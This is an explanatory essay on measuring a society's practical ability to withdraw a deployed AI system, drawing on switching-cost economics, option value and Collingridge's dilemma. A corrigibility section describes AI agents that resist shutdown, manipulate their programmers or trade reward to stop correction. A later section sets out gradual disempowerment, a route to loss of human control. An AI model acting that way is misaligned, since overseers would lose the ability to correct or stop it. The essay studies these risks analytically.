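# Measuring How Easily a Society Could Abandon a Deployed AI System

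## What abandoning an AI system would involve

When a government orders a faulty AI model out of use, every organisation that relies on it has to carry on its work some other way. The *practical reversibility* of an AI system is how quickly, and at what loss, its users could do that, whatever the law allows. Statutes set out the legal power to order a system out of use, but practical reversibility is harder to observe, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Economists and regulators have spent decades measuring something similar, the expense and difficulty of leaving a phone company, a bank or a cloud provider. Their methods may apply only partly to AI, because switching suppliers is different from giving up AI.

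Suppose hospitals use a language model to summarise patient records, insurers use it to sort claims, and a ministry uses it to draft letters. A regulator discovers that the model sometimes leaves drug allergies out of its summaries, and gives everyone a month to stop using it. (Some regulators already hold comparable powers. The US Food and Drug Administration can recall medical devices and withdraw their authorisation, as Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.) What happens in that month depends mostly on what the users can switch to.

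### Three departures

The easiest way to abandon an AI system is to replace it with another model, either an earlier version from the same supplier or a rival's product. Each organisation can make this switch on its own, and sometimes a supplier makes it for all its customers by returning them to last year's version. Users must replace both the model and whatever they have attached to it. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of how institutions keep control of AI, describes the equivalent work for an essential service that leaves its cloud provider: rewriting applications for a different interface, transferring large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring services, rebuilding fine-tuned models and retraining staff. Nearly all of this work is done only once. The only lasting effect is any difference in quality or price, and the new model may be better. The Pentagon made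 such a switch in 2026, when it moved its classified work from Anthropic's model Claude to rival models.

A single organisation might instead go back to older software or to people. Its management makes this decision, perhaps because no other model is safe enough for the task. The organisation has to replace the labour that the model was doing, so it needs a *fallback*, meaning the staff, skills, procedures and older systems that could carry on the work without the AI system. Hiring, retraining and reviving the old procedures are one-off costs, but slower work or a bigger wage bill lasts for as long as the organisation does without AI. It can still get help from outside. A hospital, for example, can recruit clerks from elsewhere or send some patients to another hospital nearby.

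None of that help is available when a whole sector goes back to human work at once. Only a regulator, a legislature or the collapse of a shared supplier can bring this about. Every hospital then needs to hire from the same pool of clerks at the same time, and none can count on its neighbours for help. The one-off costs include training people in numbers that the existing teachers may not be able to handle. The lasting losses include the benefits of AI across the sector and possibly some human abilities. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a society that has handed a capability over to AI completely, and then loses the AI, cannot recover the capability through policy alone. This result depends on the assumption that people relearn at a rate that depends on how much capability they still have, so recovery is near zero when capability is near zero. That assumption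 seems reasonable for a craft with no living practitioners, but less so for record-keeping, which people could relearn from manuals or retired colleagues.

A withdrawal order does not determine whether users will switch to another model or return to human work. If the missing allergies are specific to one model, most users will switch to another with only minor inconvenience. If every current model makes the same mistake, switching won't fix the problem, and the regulator has in effect ordered hospitals to return to human work, whether or not it meant to.

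### Where the difficulty comes from

The obstacles to leaving are of several sorts, and an organisation can face all of them together.

- Data: a hospital may have spent years correcting the model's summaries and used the corrections for *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a model on a customer's own examples. *Data portability*, the ability to take one's data out of a service in a form that another service can use, would let the hospital keep the corrections. It would still have to repeat the training.
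- Contracts: a ministry that has paid for three years of use in advance, at a discount, loses money by leaving in the first year. Frequent-flyer schemes, an example that Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives, hold on to airline passengers in a similar way.
- Integration with other software: by the time the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company's models were already part of other vendors' systems as well as the military's own, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.
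- Learned habits: claims handlers who know how to word a request so that one model answers it well must find this out again for the next.
- Lost skills: a doctor who has not summarised a record unaided for two years will probably do it worse than before. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models this loss as a cost that people pay on leaving AI, and one that grows the longer they have used it.
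- Dismissed staff: an insurer that stops hiring junior claims handlers will later have no experienced ones to promote. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out that the accounts won't reveal this, since the wage bill falls whether or not the firm has kept a supply of trained people. It proposes calculating a "rebuild time" from the skill of the staff who remain.
- Dependence on others who use the system: if insurers accept claims only in the format that the model produces, a hospital cannot easily stop using it alone. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, speak of "collective switching costs" where the choices of earlier buyers constrain later ones.

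Data, contracts, integration and habits all make it harder to change AI suppliers. Lost skills and dismissed staff hardly matter if another model can do the work, but they may be the largest obstacles if none can. A survey of how hard customers find it to change suppliers would therefore miss these two obstacles.

### Switching cost and abandonment cost

Klemperer says switching costs arise when a customer has made an investment specific to the current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. Closing one bank account and opening another is a standard example. More broadly, a *switching cost* is what a user loses in money, time, data, skill or convenience by moving from one supplier to a rival. An *abandonment cost* is what is lost when people stop using a kind of system altogether, including its future benefits.

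A little algebra keeps the two apart. Suppose that the present model is worth *v* a year to an office, a rival model is worth *w*, and doing the same work without AI is worth *h*. Moving to the rival costs *S*, once. Over *T* years (ignoring interest) the office gains by moving only if

*T*(*w* − *v*) > *S*.

If the rival is better but the gain is smaller than *S*, the office stays put. This is *lock-in*, a state in which users stay with a product they would not choose afresh, because leaving costs too much. It comes in degrees, and Farrell and Klemperer remark that it is "seldom absolute". Now suppose that the office has to give up AI entirely, and that rehiring, retraining and restoring old procedures costs *R*. Its abandonment cost is

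*R* + *T*(*v* − *h*).

That expression does not include the switching cost *S*. An office that could change AI models in an afternoon might still need years and a great deal of money to manage without any. Lambiotte calls the lost skill in his model a switching cost, but under these definitions it is part of the abandonment cost, because a user who moved to a rival AI model would not incur it.

An organisation's refusal to go back to human work also doesn't prove that it is locked in, because it may simply prefer the AI. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) makes this point formally with a model of a cost-minimising organisation whose switching costs are negligible. Once an AI system can do a task more cheaply than a person, after allowing for risk, the organisation never returns the task to a person unless conditions change, for example through new regulation or a rise in the risk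 from AI. In the algebra above, this organisation has a small *S* and a large *v* − *h*, so rules that make it easier to change supplier would not change its position.

The same goes for *multihoming*, which means using several competing services at once. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. Using several models protects well against losing one, but not against a fault they all share. Staff who move between three models also get no more practice at working without a model than staff who use one.

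Practical reversibility can't be a single number either, because how quickly a hospital could stop using its model depends on how much disruption it would accept in the meantime. It might take a day if the hospital cancelled half its clinics, and a year if it cancelled none. Tran therefore treats an alternative as feasible only relative to a particular decision, an acceptable level of service, the resources available and a time limit, and an estimate that omits these is hard to interpret.

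### Corrigibility, in a machine and in a society

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, even though rational agents by default have incentives to resist. An agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it by continuing to run, which gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off. The paper sets four minimum requirements for a corrigible system. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

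Most of the 2015 paper is about a simplified version, the *shutdown problem*. An agent pursues its normal goal unless somebody presses a button, in which case it earns a fixed reward for shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that if the reward is too low, the agent will give up some reward to keep people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent will give up some to get the button pressed. Making the two outcomes equally attractive removes both incentives in the simplest case. But none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the requirement to specified circumstances, on the ground that the desirable shutdown behaviour may differ between situations.

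*Societal corrigibility* is a society's ability to correct, replace or withdraw AI systems it has come to rely on. The term is an analogy with the corrigibility of a single machine, and there is no agreed way to measure it. The analogy breaks down first because the resistance comes from a different source. In the 2015 paper, it comes from the AI system's own goals. In the hospital case, the model may shut down as soon as its supplier tells it to, but patients' records still need to be summarised, so a society could be unable to do without even a perfectly corrigible model. Soares and colleagues also assume that the programmers can specify what a safe shutdown is, which they call unrealistic. For a society, working this out is most of the work involved in withdrawing a system.

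A society has no designated programmers, either. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that people could use an AI system's openness to correction to make it serve narrow private interests, so somebody has to decide who may make changes and through which channels. With a widely used model, regulators, courts, suppliers and hospital boards each hold part of that authority.

The requirements about repair and about preserving the ability to correct carry over better. For a society, they mean keeping fallbacks working and making sure that each new use of AI leaves the earlier ones removable. *The enrichment paradox* recommends "fire drills" in which people practise working without AI, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for safety reviews to assess whether an AI system strengthens or weakens an institution's capacity to correct errors.

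Two writers have tried to make the institutional version more exact. Rost takes the term "corrigibility" from Soares and colleagues and grades six AI governance arrangements on a four-point scale from "strong" to "failing", based on whether outside bodies have enough authority to correct, constrain or halt the system. Rost offers these grades, which are one analyst's judgments, as hypotheses for others to check. They mainly concern authority, so an arrangement could earn a high grade even if its hospitals had no fallback. Tran treats authority and fallbacks separately. "Authoritative corrigibility" means that a well-founded complaint can reach someone with the power to act on it, and "retained option value" means that a workable alternative still exists when that person acts. Tran imagines one hospital with a problem of abandonment cost, because its oversight committee can suspend an AI system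 but it has no safe fallback, and another that could migrate easily but where no one has a duty to consider the complaint. Tran also examined national indicators from the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank, and found that they largely do not measure whether exit is feasible.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, applied the word "corrigible" to technology in society before it was used for AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he called a decision highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo its effects at little expense. The book is better known for what he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and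 the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Once those harms were plain, the car was very hard to change.

As a technology is used, it undergoes *entrenchment*. Other technologies adapt to it, until changing it means changing many of them too. Collingridge thought that trying harder to predict a technology's harms was hopeless, and advised limiting the damage from mistakes instead. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists some of his remedies, including keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment. He used "control cost" to mean the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, and preferred options with low fixed costs when nobody could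 know the control cost in advance. Abandonment cost is close to being a special case of control cost, in which the remedy is to stop using the technology.

Collingridge accepted that flexibility is expensive. Croy's main objection is that someone has to decide how much to spend on it, but early on, when the spending would do the most good, no one can work out what flexibility is worth. If no one in 1908 could foresee smog, no one could work out what monitoring it was worth either. Croy adds that knowing mistakes will happen doesn't justify the expense, because the mistakes may be trivial. He argues instead that most technologies are in neither of Collingridge's two conditions, because people can predict their effects to some degree and get better at it with experience.

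Croy's objection is strong against a rule that every technology must be easy to reverse, but weaker for an AI model that hospitals already use. In that case, a regulator can find out which wards depend on the model, what they did before and who still remembers how to do it. This information improves as use spreads, but the hospitals also become more dependent on the model. That is a reason to start collecting the information before anyone needs to order hospitals to stop using it.

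## Why individual costs of leaving do not add up to society's cost

A regulator would probably misjudge the cost of withdrawing an AI system by adding up estimates from every organisation that uses it, because each organisation would estimate its own cost as if it were the only one leaving.

### A hundred firms

Suppose that 100 insurers use the same model to sort claims. If only one insurer gave it up, that insurer would lose $8 million: $2 million from going back to human work and $6 million in business lost to rivals that still settle claims faster. Adding up this loss for all 100 insurers gives $800 million. But if the regulator withdraws the model from all of them, no insurer loses business to faster rivals, so each loses only $2 million and the collective cost is $200 million. The $6 million drops out of the total because the business one insurer would lose by leaving alone would go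 to its competitors.

The sum can also be too low, because all 100 insurers would be hiring from the same pool of claims handlers. They would bid up wages, fill posts with novices and let claims pile up. If each insurer loses 20 this way, the collective cost is 2,000, and the survey's total of 800 is less than half of that. The cost to society still differs somewhat from 2,000, because the extra wages are a loss to the insurers but a gain to the claims handlers, and the insurers' answers leave out the losses of policyholders who wait months for their money.

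Both effects can occur in the same sector. If there are enough spare claims handlers for 30 insurers, the cost of leaving falls from 8 to about 6 as the first 30 leave, because fewer faster rivals remain to take their business. After that, each departure makes hiring harder, and the cost rises towards 20. A survey that asks insurers only about leaving by themselves measures just the initial cost of 8.

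### How users get stuck

Adding up individual switching costs works reasonably well when they are independent, like the paperwork of changing banks, but fails when each customer's cost depends on what other customers do. Farrell and Klemperer's survey of the theory covers both switching costs and *network effects*, which arise when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Because of network effects, users who would all be better off with a new product may each wait for somebody else to move first.

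*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, showed how a market could settle on the worse product in the first place. In one example, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B is worth only 4. Both improve with use, but B improves faster. After 30 adoptions either would be worth 13, and after 100 A would be worth 20 and B would be worth 34. Adopters arrive one at a time and choose whichever is worth more at that moment, so they all choose A, and B never gets the users it needs to overtake it. Arthur's main model has two kinds of adopter with opposite preferences, who arrive in random order. Eventually chance gives one technology such a large lead that even people who prefer the other choose it. The market is then locked in to the leading technology, and nobody could have predicted which one that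 would be.

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gives a real example. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout made them so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days. He attributed QWERTY's persistence partly to the difficulty of reversing investment in typists' skills. Converting a machine to a new layout became cheap, but retraining a typist did not, so machines were adapted to the layout typists already knew.

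In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard. They found the Navy trial badly designed and suspected that Dvorak was involved in it. They also cited a 1956 government trial in which retraining did not pay for itself. In later work they distinguished outcomes that people regret only in hindsight from outcomes that people could have improved at the time for a net gain. Only the second kind is inefficient, and they argued that proven cases are rare. If a better technology exists, its owner can make money by subsidising the first users to switch.

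This is a good reason not to treat every entrenched product as a mistake. But it applies less when the alternative is to do without AI, because no company owns human record-keeping and stands to profit from subsidising a return to it. A regulator's problem also doesn't depend on whether the original choice was inefficient, since hospitals may have been right to adopt a model and still find it very expensive to give up.

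### Switching costs and prices

Regulators cannot use a supplier's prices to measure how hard it is to leave, even though suppliers with captive customers might be expected to charge more. Cabral (2012) shows why in *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*. In his model, two sellers compete indefinitely for each buyer, and a buyer who changes seller pays a switching cost. Each seller can offer one price to its own customers and another to its rival's.

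A switching cost can push prices up or down. A seller can charge its existing customers more because they would have to pay to leave, which Cabral calls the harvesting effect. But a customer who will find it hard to leave later is worth more to win now, so both sellers cut their prices, which is the investment effect. When the switching cost is small, the current supplier's higher price and the rival's lower one roughly cancel out, and the investment effect lowers the average price. When the switching cost is large, nearly all buyers stay with their supplier, the harvesting effect outweighs the investment effect, and the average price rises with the switching cost.

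Suppose that buyers' tastes follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) and that sellers value next period's profit at 90% of this period's. Cabral's formulas then give an average price of 2 above cost, in arbitrary units, when switching is free. The average falls to about 0.9 at a switching cost of 5 and returns to 2 at about 22. So the same average price is consistent with buyers who can leave whenever they like and with buyers who hardly ever leave. The gap between the two sellers' offers does differ. With free switching both charge 2, but with a switching cost of 22 the present supplier charges 2.9 while the rival would pay a buyer 16 to switch. Discounts for new customers are therefore better evidence of how easily buyers can leave than the average price is, at least where sellers can tell new customers from old ones, as the model assumes.

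An AI system's low price is even worse evidence about the cost of abandoning it. Cutting the price widens the gap between the value users get from the system and the value they get from human work, which raises the cost of giving the system up.

### Paying people to leave

Economists can compare leaving alone with leaving together by offering people money. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) report doing this in 2023 with American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They asked each user how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then asked how much the user would need if all the other participating students at the university had also been offered money to leave. Finally, they asked whether the user would pay, or want to be paid, to have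 all the participating students leave, themselves included. A computer would draw a real offer at random for a selected student, whose earlier answers would determine whether it went ahead, so students had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Wants this much to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Wants this much to leave when the others have offers too | $39 | $37 |
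| Would pay this much for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

Adding up the TikTok users' answers about leaving alone gives a total cost to them of about $20,000 for a four-week shutdown. Adding up their answers about leaving together gives a gain of about $9,000, so in this case the sum of individual costs even has the wrong sign.

The two questions differ in their *outside option*, which in a model of choice means buying none of the products on offer. Someone who quits TikTok while their friends stay misses whatever the friends are doing there, but not if everyone quits together. The difference between the two valuations is the harm that other people's use does to a non-user, and it corresponds to the 6 in the insurers' 8. When that harm is large enough, people use a product that they wish did not exist, which Bursztyn and colleagues call a product market trap. *Product market traps in social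 media*, a later brief from the same team (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that 83% of the students who did not use TikTok would pay something for their campus to be without it. As a check, the researchers put the same questions to users of map apps, which people mostly use alone, and those users still wanted a substantial payment when everyone would lose the apps together.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached were willing to take part, and people who would hate to leave probably refused more often. The Instagram users also put the chance that the mass deactivation would happen at only about 45%. But those who thought it more likely were more in favor of everyone leaving, so these doubts may have made the trap look smaller than it is.

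Valuations of generative AI now exist too, but they mostly concern one person giving it up while others keep it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American adults whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, they estimated that the average user would want $98 in July 2025 (1,491 respondents) and $124.50 in March 2026 (1,908 respondents). A minority of enthusiasts pull these averages up. Half of all users would have accepted about $3 in 2025 and about $11 in 2026, while 12% turned down even $500.

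Brynjolfsson and colleagues then multiplied the average by the number of American users and by 12 months to get a consumer benefit of $172 billion a year. *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen's web page updating the estimate, gives $183 billion for July 2026, with more users but a slightly lower value for each. The estimate is a sensible measure of what consumers gain from AI when everyone else has it too, but as a measure of what it would cost society to give up AI, it has the same flaw as the insurers' 800. It includes whatever people would pay just to keep up with other users, and it leaves out the shortages that would follow if everybody stopped at once. The question was also hypothetical, since nobody had to give anything up.

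Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) came closer to the collective question in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*. They asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. Each parent gave four answers, supposing that 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in the state used AI. The amount was more than 60% higher at 80% use than at 20%. In the main experiment, with 993 American parents, the researchers told about half of them about a trial in which high school students who had used AI freely later scored nearly 20% worse in quantitative reasoning when tested without it. The warning hardly changed what parents would pay, but 57% of the warned parents preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

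In follow-up experiments, parents who heard that more teenagers used AI did not rate it noticeably higher or become less keen on a ban. Fear of falling behind is therefore a likelier explanation than parents inferring from other families' use that the AI is good. The study suggests that for schoolwork, as for TikTok, people's answers about leaving on their own overstate what a general withdrawal would cost them. It did not measure the size of the difference, because the question about a ban was yes or no, with no money attached. The researchers also excluded about half the parents, who failed a question about how the payment worked.

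None of these answers can substitute for an organisation's. Someone who gives up AI for a month can postpone harder tasks until it comes back, but a hospital can't delay treating its patients. A month's break also doesn't involve rehiring or retraining anyone. The amount a nurse would accept to go without a chatbot leaves out most of the effect on the ward. Researchers can make a student follow through on a choice about TikTok, but they can't easily do the same with an insurer, which has a strong incentive to exaggerate its losses if it thinks a regulator is deciding whether to withdraw the model it uses.

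### The value of being able to go back

The ability to leave has value even before anybody wants to leave. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974) and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Claude Henry, 1974) show that people who base a decision on average outcomes alone will be too quick to do things they can't undo, because they overlook what they might learn later and could then act on. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open *option value*.

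Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to use an AI model in its benefits offices for the next two years. There is a 70% chance that the model is sound and using it gains 10 a year, and a 30% chance that it makes hidden mistakes and using it loses 20 a year. The ministry will learn which is true at the end of the first year.

The expected value of using the model for one year is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the ministry dismisses its clerks now and cannot go back, it can expect 2 over two years. If it waits a year and adopts the model only if it is sound, it can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting is much better, even though adopting now has a positive expected value.

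If the ministry can reverse its decision, adopting now is best. It expects to gain 1 in the first year and 7 in the second, when it keeps the model only if it is sound, for a total of 8, compared with 2 if it adopts with no way back. How much it should pay to keep enough clerks and old procedures to make reversal possible depends on whether it could wait instead. If it has to adopt now, the ability to reverse is worth up to 6. If it can wait, that ability is worth only 1, because waiting would already gain it 7.

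These figures depend on the 30% and on the size of the harm, and Croy said nobody knows this sort of thing early in a technology's life. They also depend on whose costs and benefits are counted. A ministry that keeps its clerks pays their wages, but some of the benefit goes to others, such as a neighbouring agency that could borrow them in an emergency. If each organisation weighs only its own option value, together they will keep too few fallbacks.

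### Adopting slowly or quickly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector uses an old technology and can adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster, by which they mean that it turns out to have many harmful uses. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If it does come, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage, and some of them will be unable to go back. A planner who cares about everyone should adopt the new technology in a sector only when

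gain now > chance of disaster now × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck.

If there is no chance of being stuck, the right-hand side is zero, and the planner should adopt the new technology wherever it already produces more than the old one. Irreversibility is therefore the only reason to go slowly in this model. Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Unregulated firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. The paper's remedies are taxes that differ by sector or, where those are impractical, a ban in the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely enough.

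In the model, each sector's chance of being stuck is fixed and independent of the others, which is probably too optimistic. If hospitals, insurers and ministries would all need the same clerks to replace the system, each becomes more likely to be stuck as the others adopt it. This strengthens the argument for adopting slowly.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to a different assumption, that society learns about harms simply by letting time pass. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption, and Gans calls such learning "lab learning". He instead assumes that people discover harms only by using AI, and that wider use reveals them sooner.

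| How the ministry learns | Adopt now, no way back | Adopt now, can go back | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| With time | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Only through use | 2 | 8 | 1 |

If the mistakes show up only in use, a ministry that waits a year learns nothing about them and loses a year of benefits. Adopting now is better than waiting, whether or not the ministry can go back. If it can go back, it should try the model even if it expects a loss at first. With a 40% chance of hidden mistakes, the expected value is −2 in the first year but 6 in the second, because the ministry will drop the model if it is faulty.

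When the ministry cannot reverse adoption, it can do better by starting with only some of its offices. Gans assumes that the chance of noticing a real harm equals the share of possible users who have adopted. Under that assumption and the original 30% risk, the best plan is to start in about 58% of the offices, which is worth about 3. Starting in more offices would reveal mistakes sooner but leave more of them stuck with a faulty model.

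Which assumption is better depends on the harm. A hospital could find out that a model omits drug allergies by running it on old records, without using it on any patients. Gans accepts that such testing works for medicines and building materials, but points out that it can miss harms that come from people changing their behaviour. It might not show, for example, whether doctors lose the ability to summarise a record, or how hard a model is to withdraw. His argument has a weak point here, because his model assumes that the ministry learns of the harm after one period and that going back is either possible or impossible throughout. If clerks leave within two years and the harm takes five to appear, Collingridge's dilemma returns, because wide adoption will reveal the harm only once the ministry can no longer go back.

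Despite their disagreement, both papers give reasons to spend money on reversibility. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a lower chance of being stuck allows society to adopt AI sooner. In Gans's model, reversibility reduces the losses from learning by trying. In a newspaper commentary, Gans (2024) called for institutional and infrastructure reforms to make AI adoption more reversible. His paper also recommends public funding for AI designs that the market neglects, so that society has an alternative if the dominant design proves harmful.

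### When nobody can leave first

A regulator can make all 100 insurers leave together. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that there may be nobody who can do the same for AI as a whole. It says economies and governments have served people's interests partly because firms needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. A firm or state that holds back from using AI loses ground to competitors that use it, so none can safely hold back alone. The effects also reinforce each other, since firms that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence the politicians who might restrict it. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and each step may look sensible to whoever takes it.

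In the insurers' terms, the business a firm loses by leaving alone grows from 6 to enough to bankrupt it, and the cost of leaving together rises from 2 towards 20 as human skills fade. A national regulator can solve the first problem among firms at home, but the same problem remains between countries, because foreign firms would keep the system. The study of parents offers some support for the mechanism on a small scale, and Bursztyn and colleagues compare the parents they studied to firms and countries that adopt AI quickly for fear of falling behind. A permanent loss of human control would be on a far larger scale, and nobody has measured how strong the pressure to keep the system is there.

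One reply from critics is that countries sometimes agree to give up useful things. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although competition might have kept any one country from acting alone. But industry had substitutes for those chemicals, so the treaty is a better precedent for replacing a faulty kind of AI than for doing without AI.

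Another reply is that AI systems that faithfully serve their users would warn them of the danger and help them negotiate a way out. Kulveit answered arguments like this in a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), complaining that people tend to move the hard part of the problem somewhere else instead of solving it. Good advice would help the insurers see that they should all leave together, but they would still need someone with the authority to enforce the agreement, since each would gain by breaking it.

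Critics can also say that some organisations face much less competition than the argument requires. Competition is fierce among exporters and armed forces, but a benefits office doesn't lose claimants to a faster office in the next town, and a public hospital with a waiting list won't close because another hospital writes its summaries more quickly. Organisations like these could give up a model without waiting for others to do the same. If they can't, it is most likely because they no longer have the staff to do the work.

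## Estimating switching costs from prices and choices

Economists can't tell much about how hard it is to leave a supplier from its average price alone, but they can estimate switching costs by combining prices with other information. The simplest way is to ask customers. Amante and Vareda's *Improving consumer mobility in the mobile voice services market* uses a survey of Portuguese mobile phone users to estimate that changing operator costs more than €13, or 57% of an average month's spending. The hardest part was telling everyone the new phone number. A regulator could survey AI users in a similar way fairly cheaply, but people who have never changed supplier can only guess what it would be like. Most economists therefore prefer to infer the cost from what firms charge and what customers do.

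### Shy's formula

The method that needs the least data comes from Shy (2002), in *A quick-and-easy method for estimating switching costs*. It uses only prices and numbers of customers. Suppose that firms A and B sell the same product at prices p_A and p_B, and have N_A and N_B customers. A customer who moves from A to B pays B's price plus a switching cost, S_A. To win A's customers, B therefore has to charge slightly less than p_A − S_A. It would then serve everybody, but at this lower price. B gains nothing by undercutting A as long as

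p_B × N_B ≥ (p_A − S_A) × (N_A + N_B).

The left side is what B earns now and the right side is what it would earn by taking the whole market. Shy assumes that A charges as much as it can without provoking B, so the two sides are equal. Rearranging gives

S_A = p_A − p_B × N_B / (N_A + N_B).

The formula for the cost of leaving B is the same, with the letters swapped. If both firms charge 20 and A has 60 of the 100 customers, S_A is 20 − 20 × 0.4 = 12, and S_B is 20 − 20 × 0.6 = 8. To win A's customers, B would have to cut its price to 8. It would then earn 800 from 100 customers, the same as it already earns from 40 customers paying 20.

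Salies (2012), in *Asymmetric switching costs can improve the predictive power of Shy's model*, found a gap in the derivation. Shy assumed that both firms' customers have the same switching cost, which implies that the larger firm charges less. In real data, the larger firm often charges more, and Shy's own estimates of the switching cost differ between firms. Salies rebuilt the model with a separate switching cost for each firm's customers and, under some conditions, arrived at the same formula. In this version a switching cost can be negative, because it is the trouble of moving minus any extra value the customer sees in the rival.

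Shy applied the formula to two markets. Israel's two mobile operators used different standards, so customers who switched needed a new phone, and the estimated switching cost was about the price of an average phone. For most Finnish banks in 1997, the estimates ranged from zero to 11% of the average customer's balance. The estimated cost of leaving one bank was $464.

Two decades later, Takalo repeated the exercise in *Switching Costs in the Finnish Retail Deposit Market* (2020). When there are more than two banks, the method assumes that each bank worries about being undercut by the smallest one, and that the smallest worries about being undercut by the largest.

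| Bank | Share of deposits | Lifetime fees | Estimated switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OP Group | 37.5% | €1,550 | €1,392 |
| Nordea | 27.7% | €1,517 | €1,311 |
| Danske Bank | 12.5% | €1,505 | €1,110 |
| Savings Banks | 4.1% | €1,599 | €202 |

Takalo suggests that the OP Group's customers face the highest cost because its loyalty scheme has locked them in. That may be true, but the table is weak evidence for it. The four banks' fees are within about 6% of one another, so nearly all the variation in the last column comes from the market shares. If the OP Group and the Savings Banks had charged the fees they did but been equally large, the formula would have given about €750 for the OP Group and €820 for the Savings Banks. A bank can be large because its customers are stuck, because it is good, or because it has a branch in every town, and the formula counts all of these as switching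 costs.

The choice of time period matters just as much. Takalo adds up the fees a customer would pay over a lifetime, assuming that people change banks only once. Using a single year's fees instead lowers the estimate for the OP Group from €1,392 to about €53.

The formula is probably safer for comparing the same firm at different times. Carlsson and Löfgren (2006), in *Airline choice, switching costs and frequent flyer programmes*, used it on Swedish domestic flights from 1992 to 2002. They estimated the average cost of leaving SAS, the national carrier, at 2,411 kronor, almost 70% of the ticket price. They regard this as an upper limit because they used the price of the most flexible tickets. Much of this cost reflected quality, such as more frequent departures. SAS extended its loyalty scheme to domestic routes in 1997, and a court restricted the scheme in 2001. After allowing for departure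 frequency, they found that the cost of leaving SAS was about 410 kronor higher while the scheme ran without restrictions, though they could not distinguish switching costs from habit.

There are also doubts about the pricing rule itself. Magnani, Manenti and Valbonesi (2020) point out in *Measuring Switching Costs in the Italian Residential Electricity Market* that in ordinary price competition with switching costs, there is no pair of prices that both firms would keep. Shy's undercutting rule is a substitute for the usual equilibrium. Salies mentions two laboratory experiments that found only weak evidence for the rule, although both tested the version in which all switching costs are equal. At best, the formula measures what Magnani and colleagues say they measured, which is any friction that keeps customers from acting on the prices they see.

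Other methods learn more from industry-wide figures by tracking them over time. *Estimating switching costs* (2003) models banks that set interest rates knowing that some borrowers will stay and others will move, and uses changes in rates and market shares to estimate the probability that a borrower moves. For Norwegian bank loans, it estimates a switching cost of 4.1% of the loan, about a third of the average interest rate. This method avoids Shy's assumption that all of a firm's customers leave together, but it still relies on a theory of how banks set rates because it has no data on individual borrowers.

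### Choice models

When researchers know how many customers moved, and at what prices, they can model the customer's decision directly. A typical model gives each supplier a score, or *utility*:

utility = quality − *a* × price + lasting taste − *s* (only if the customer changes supplier) + chance.

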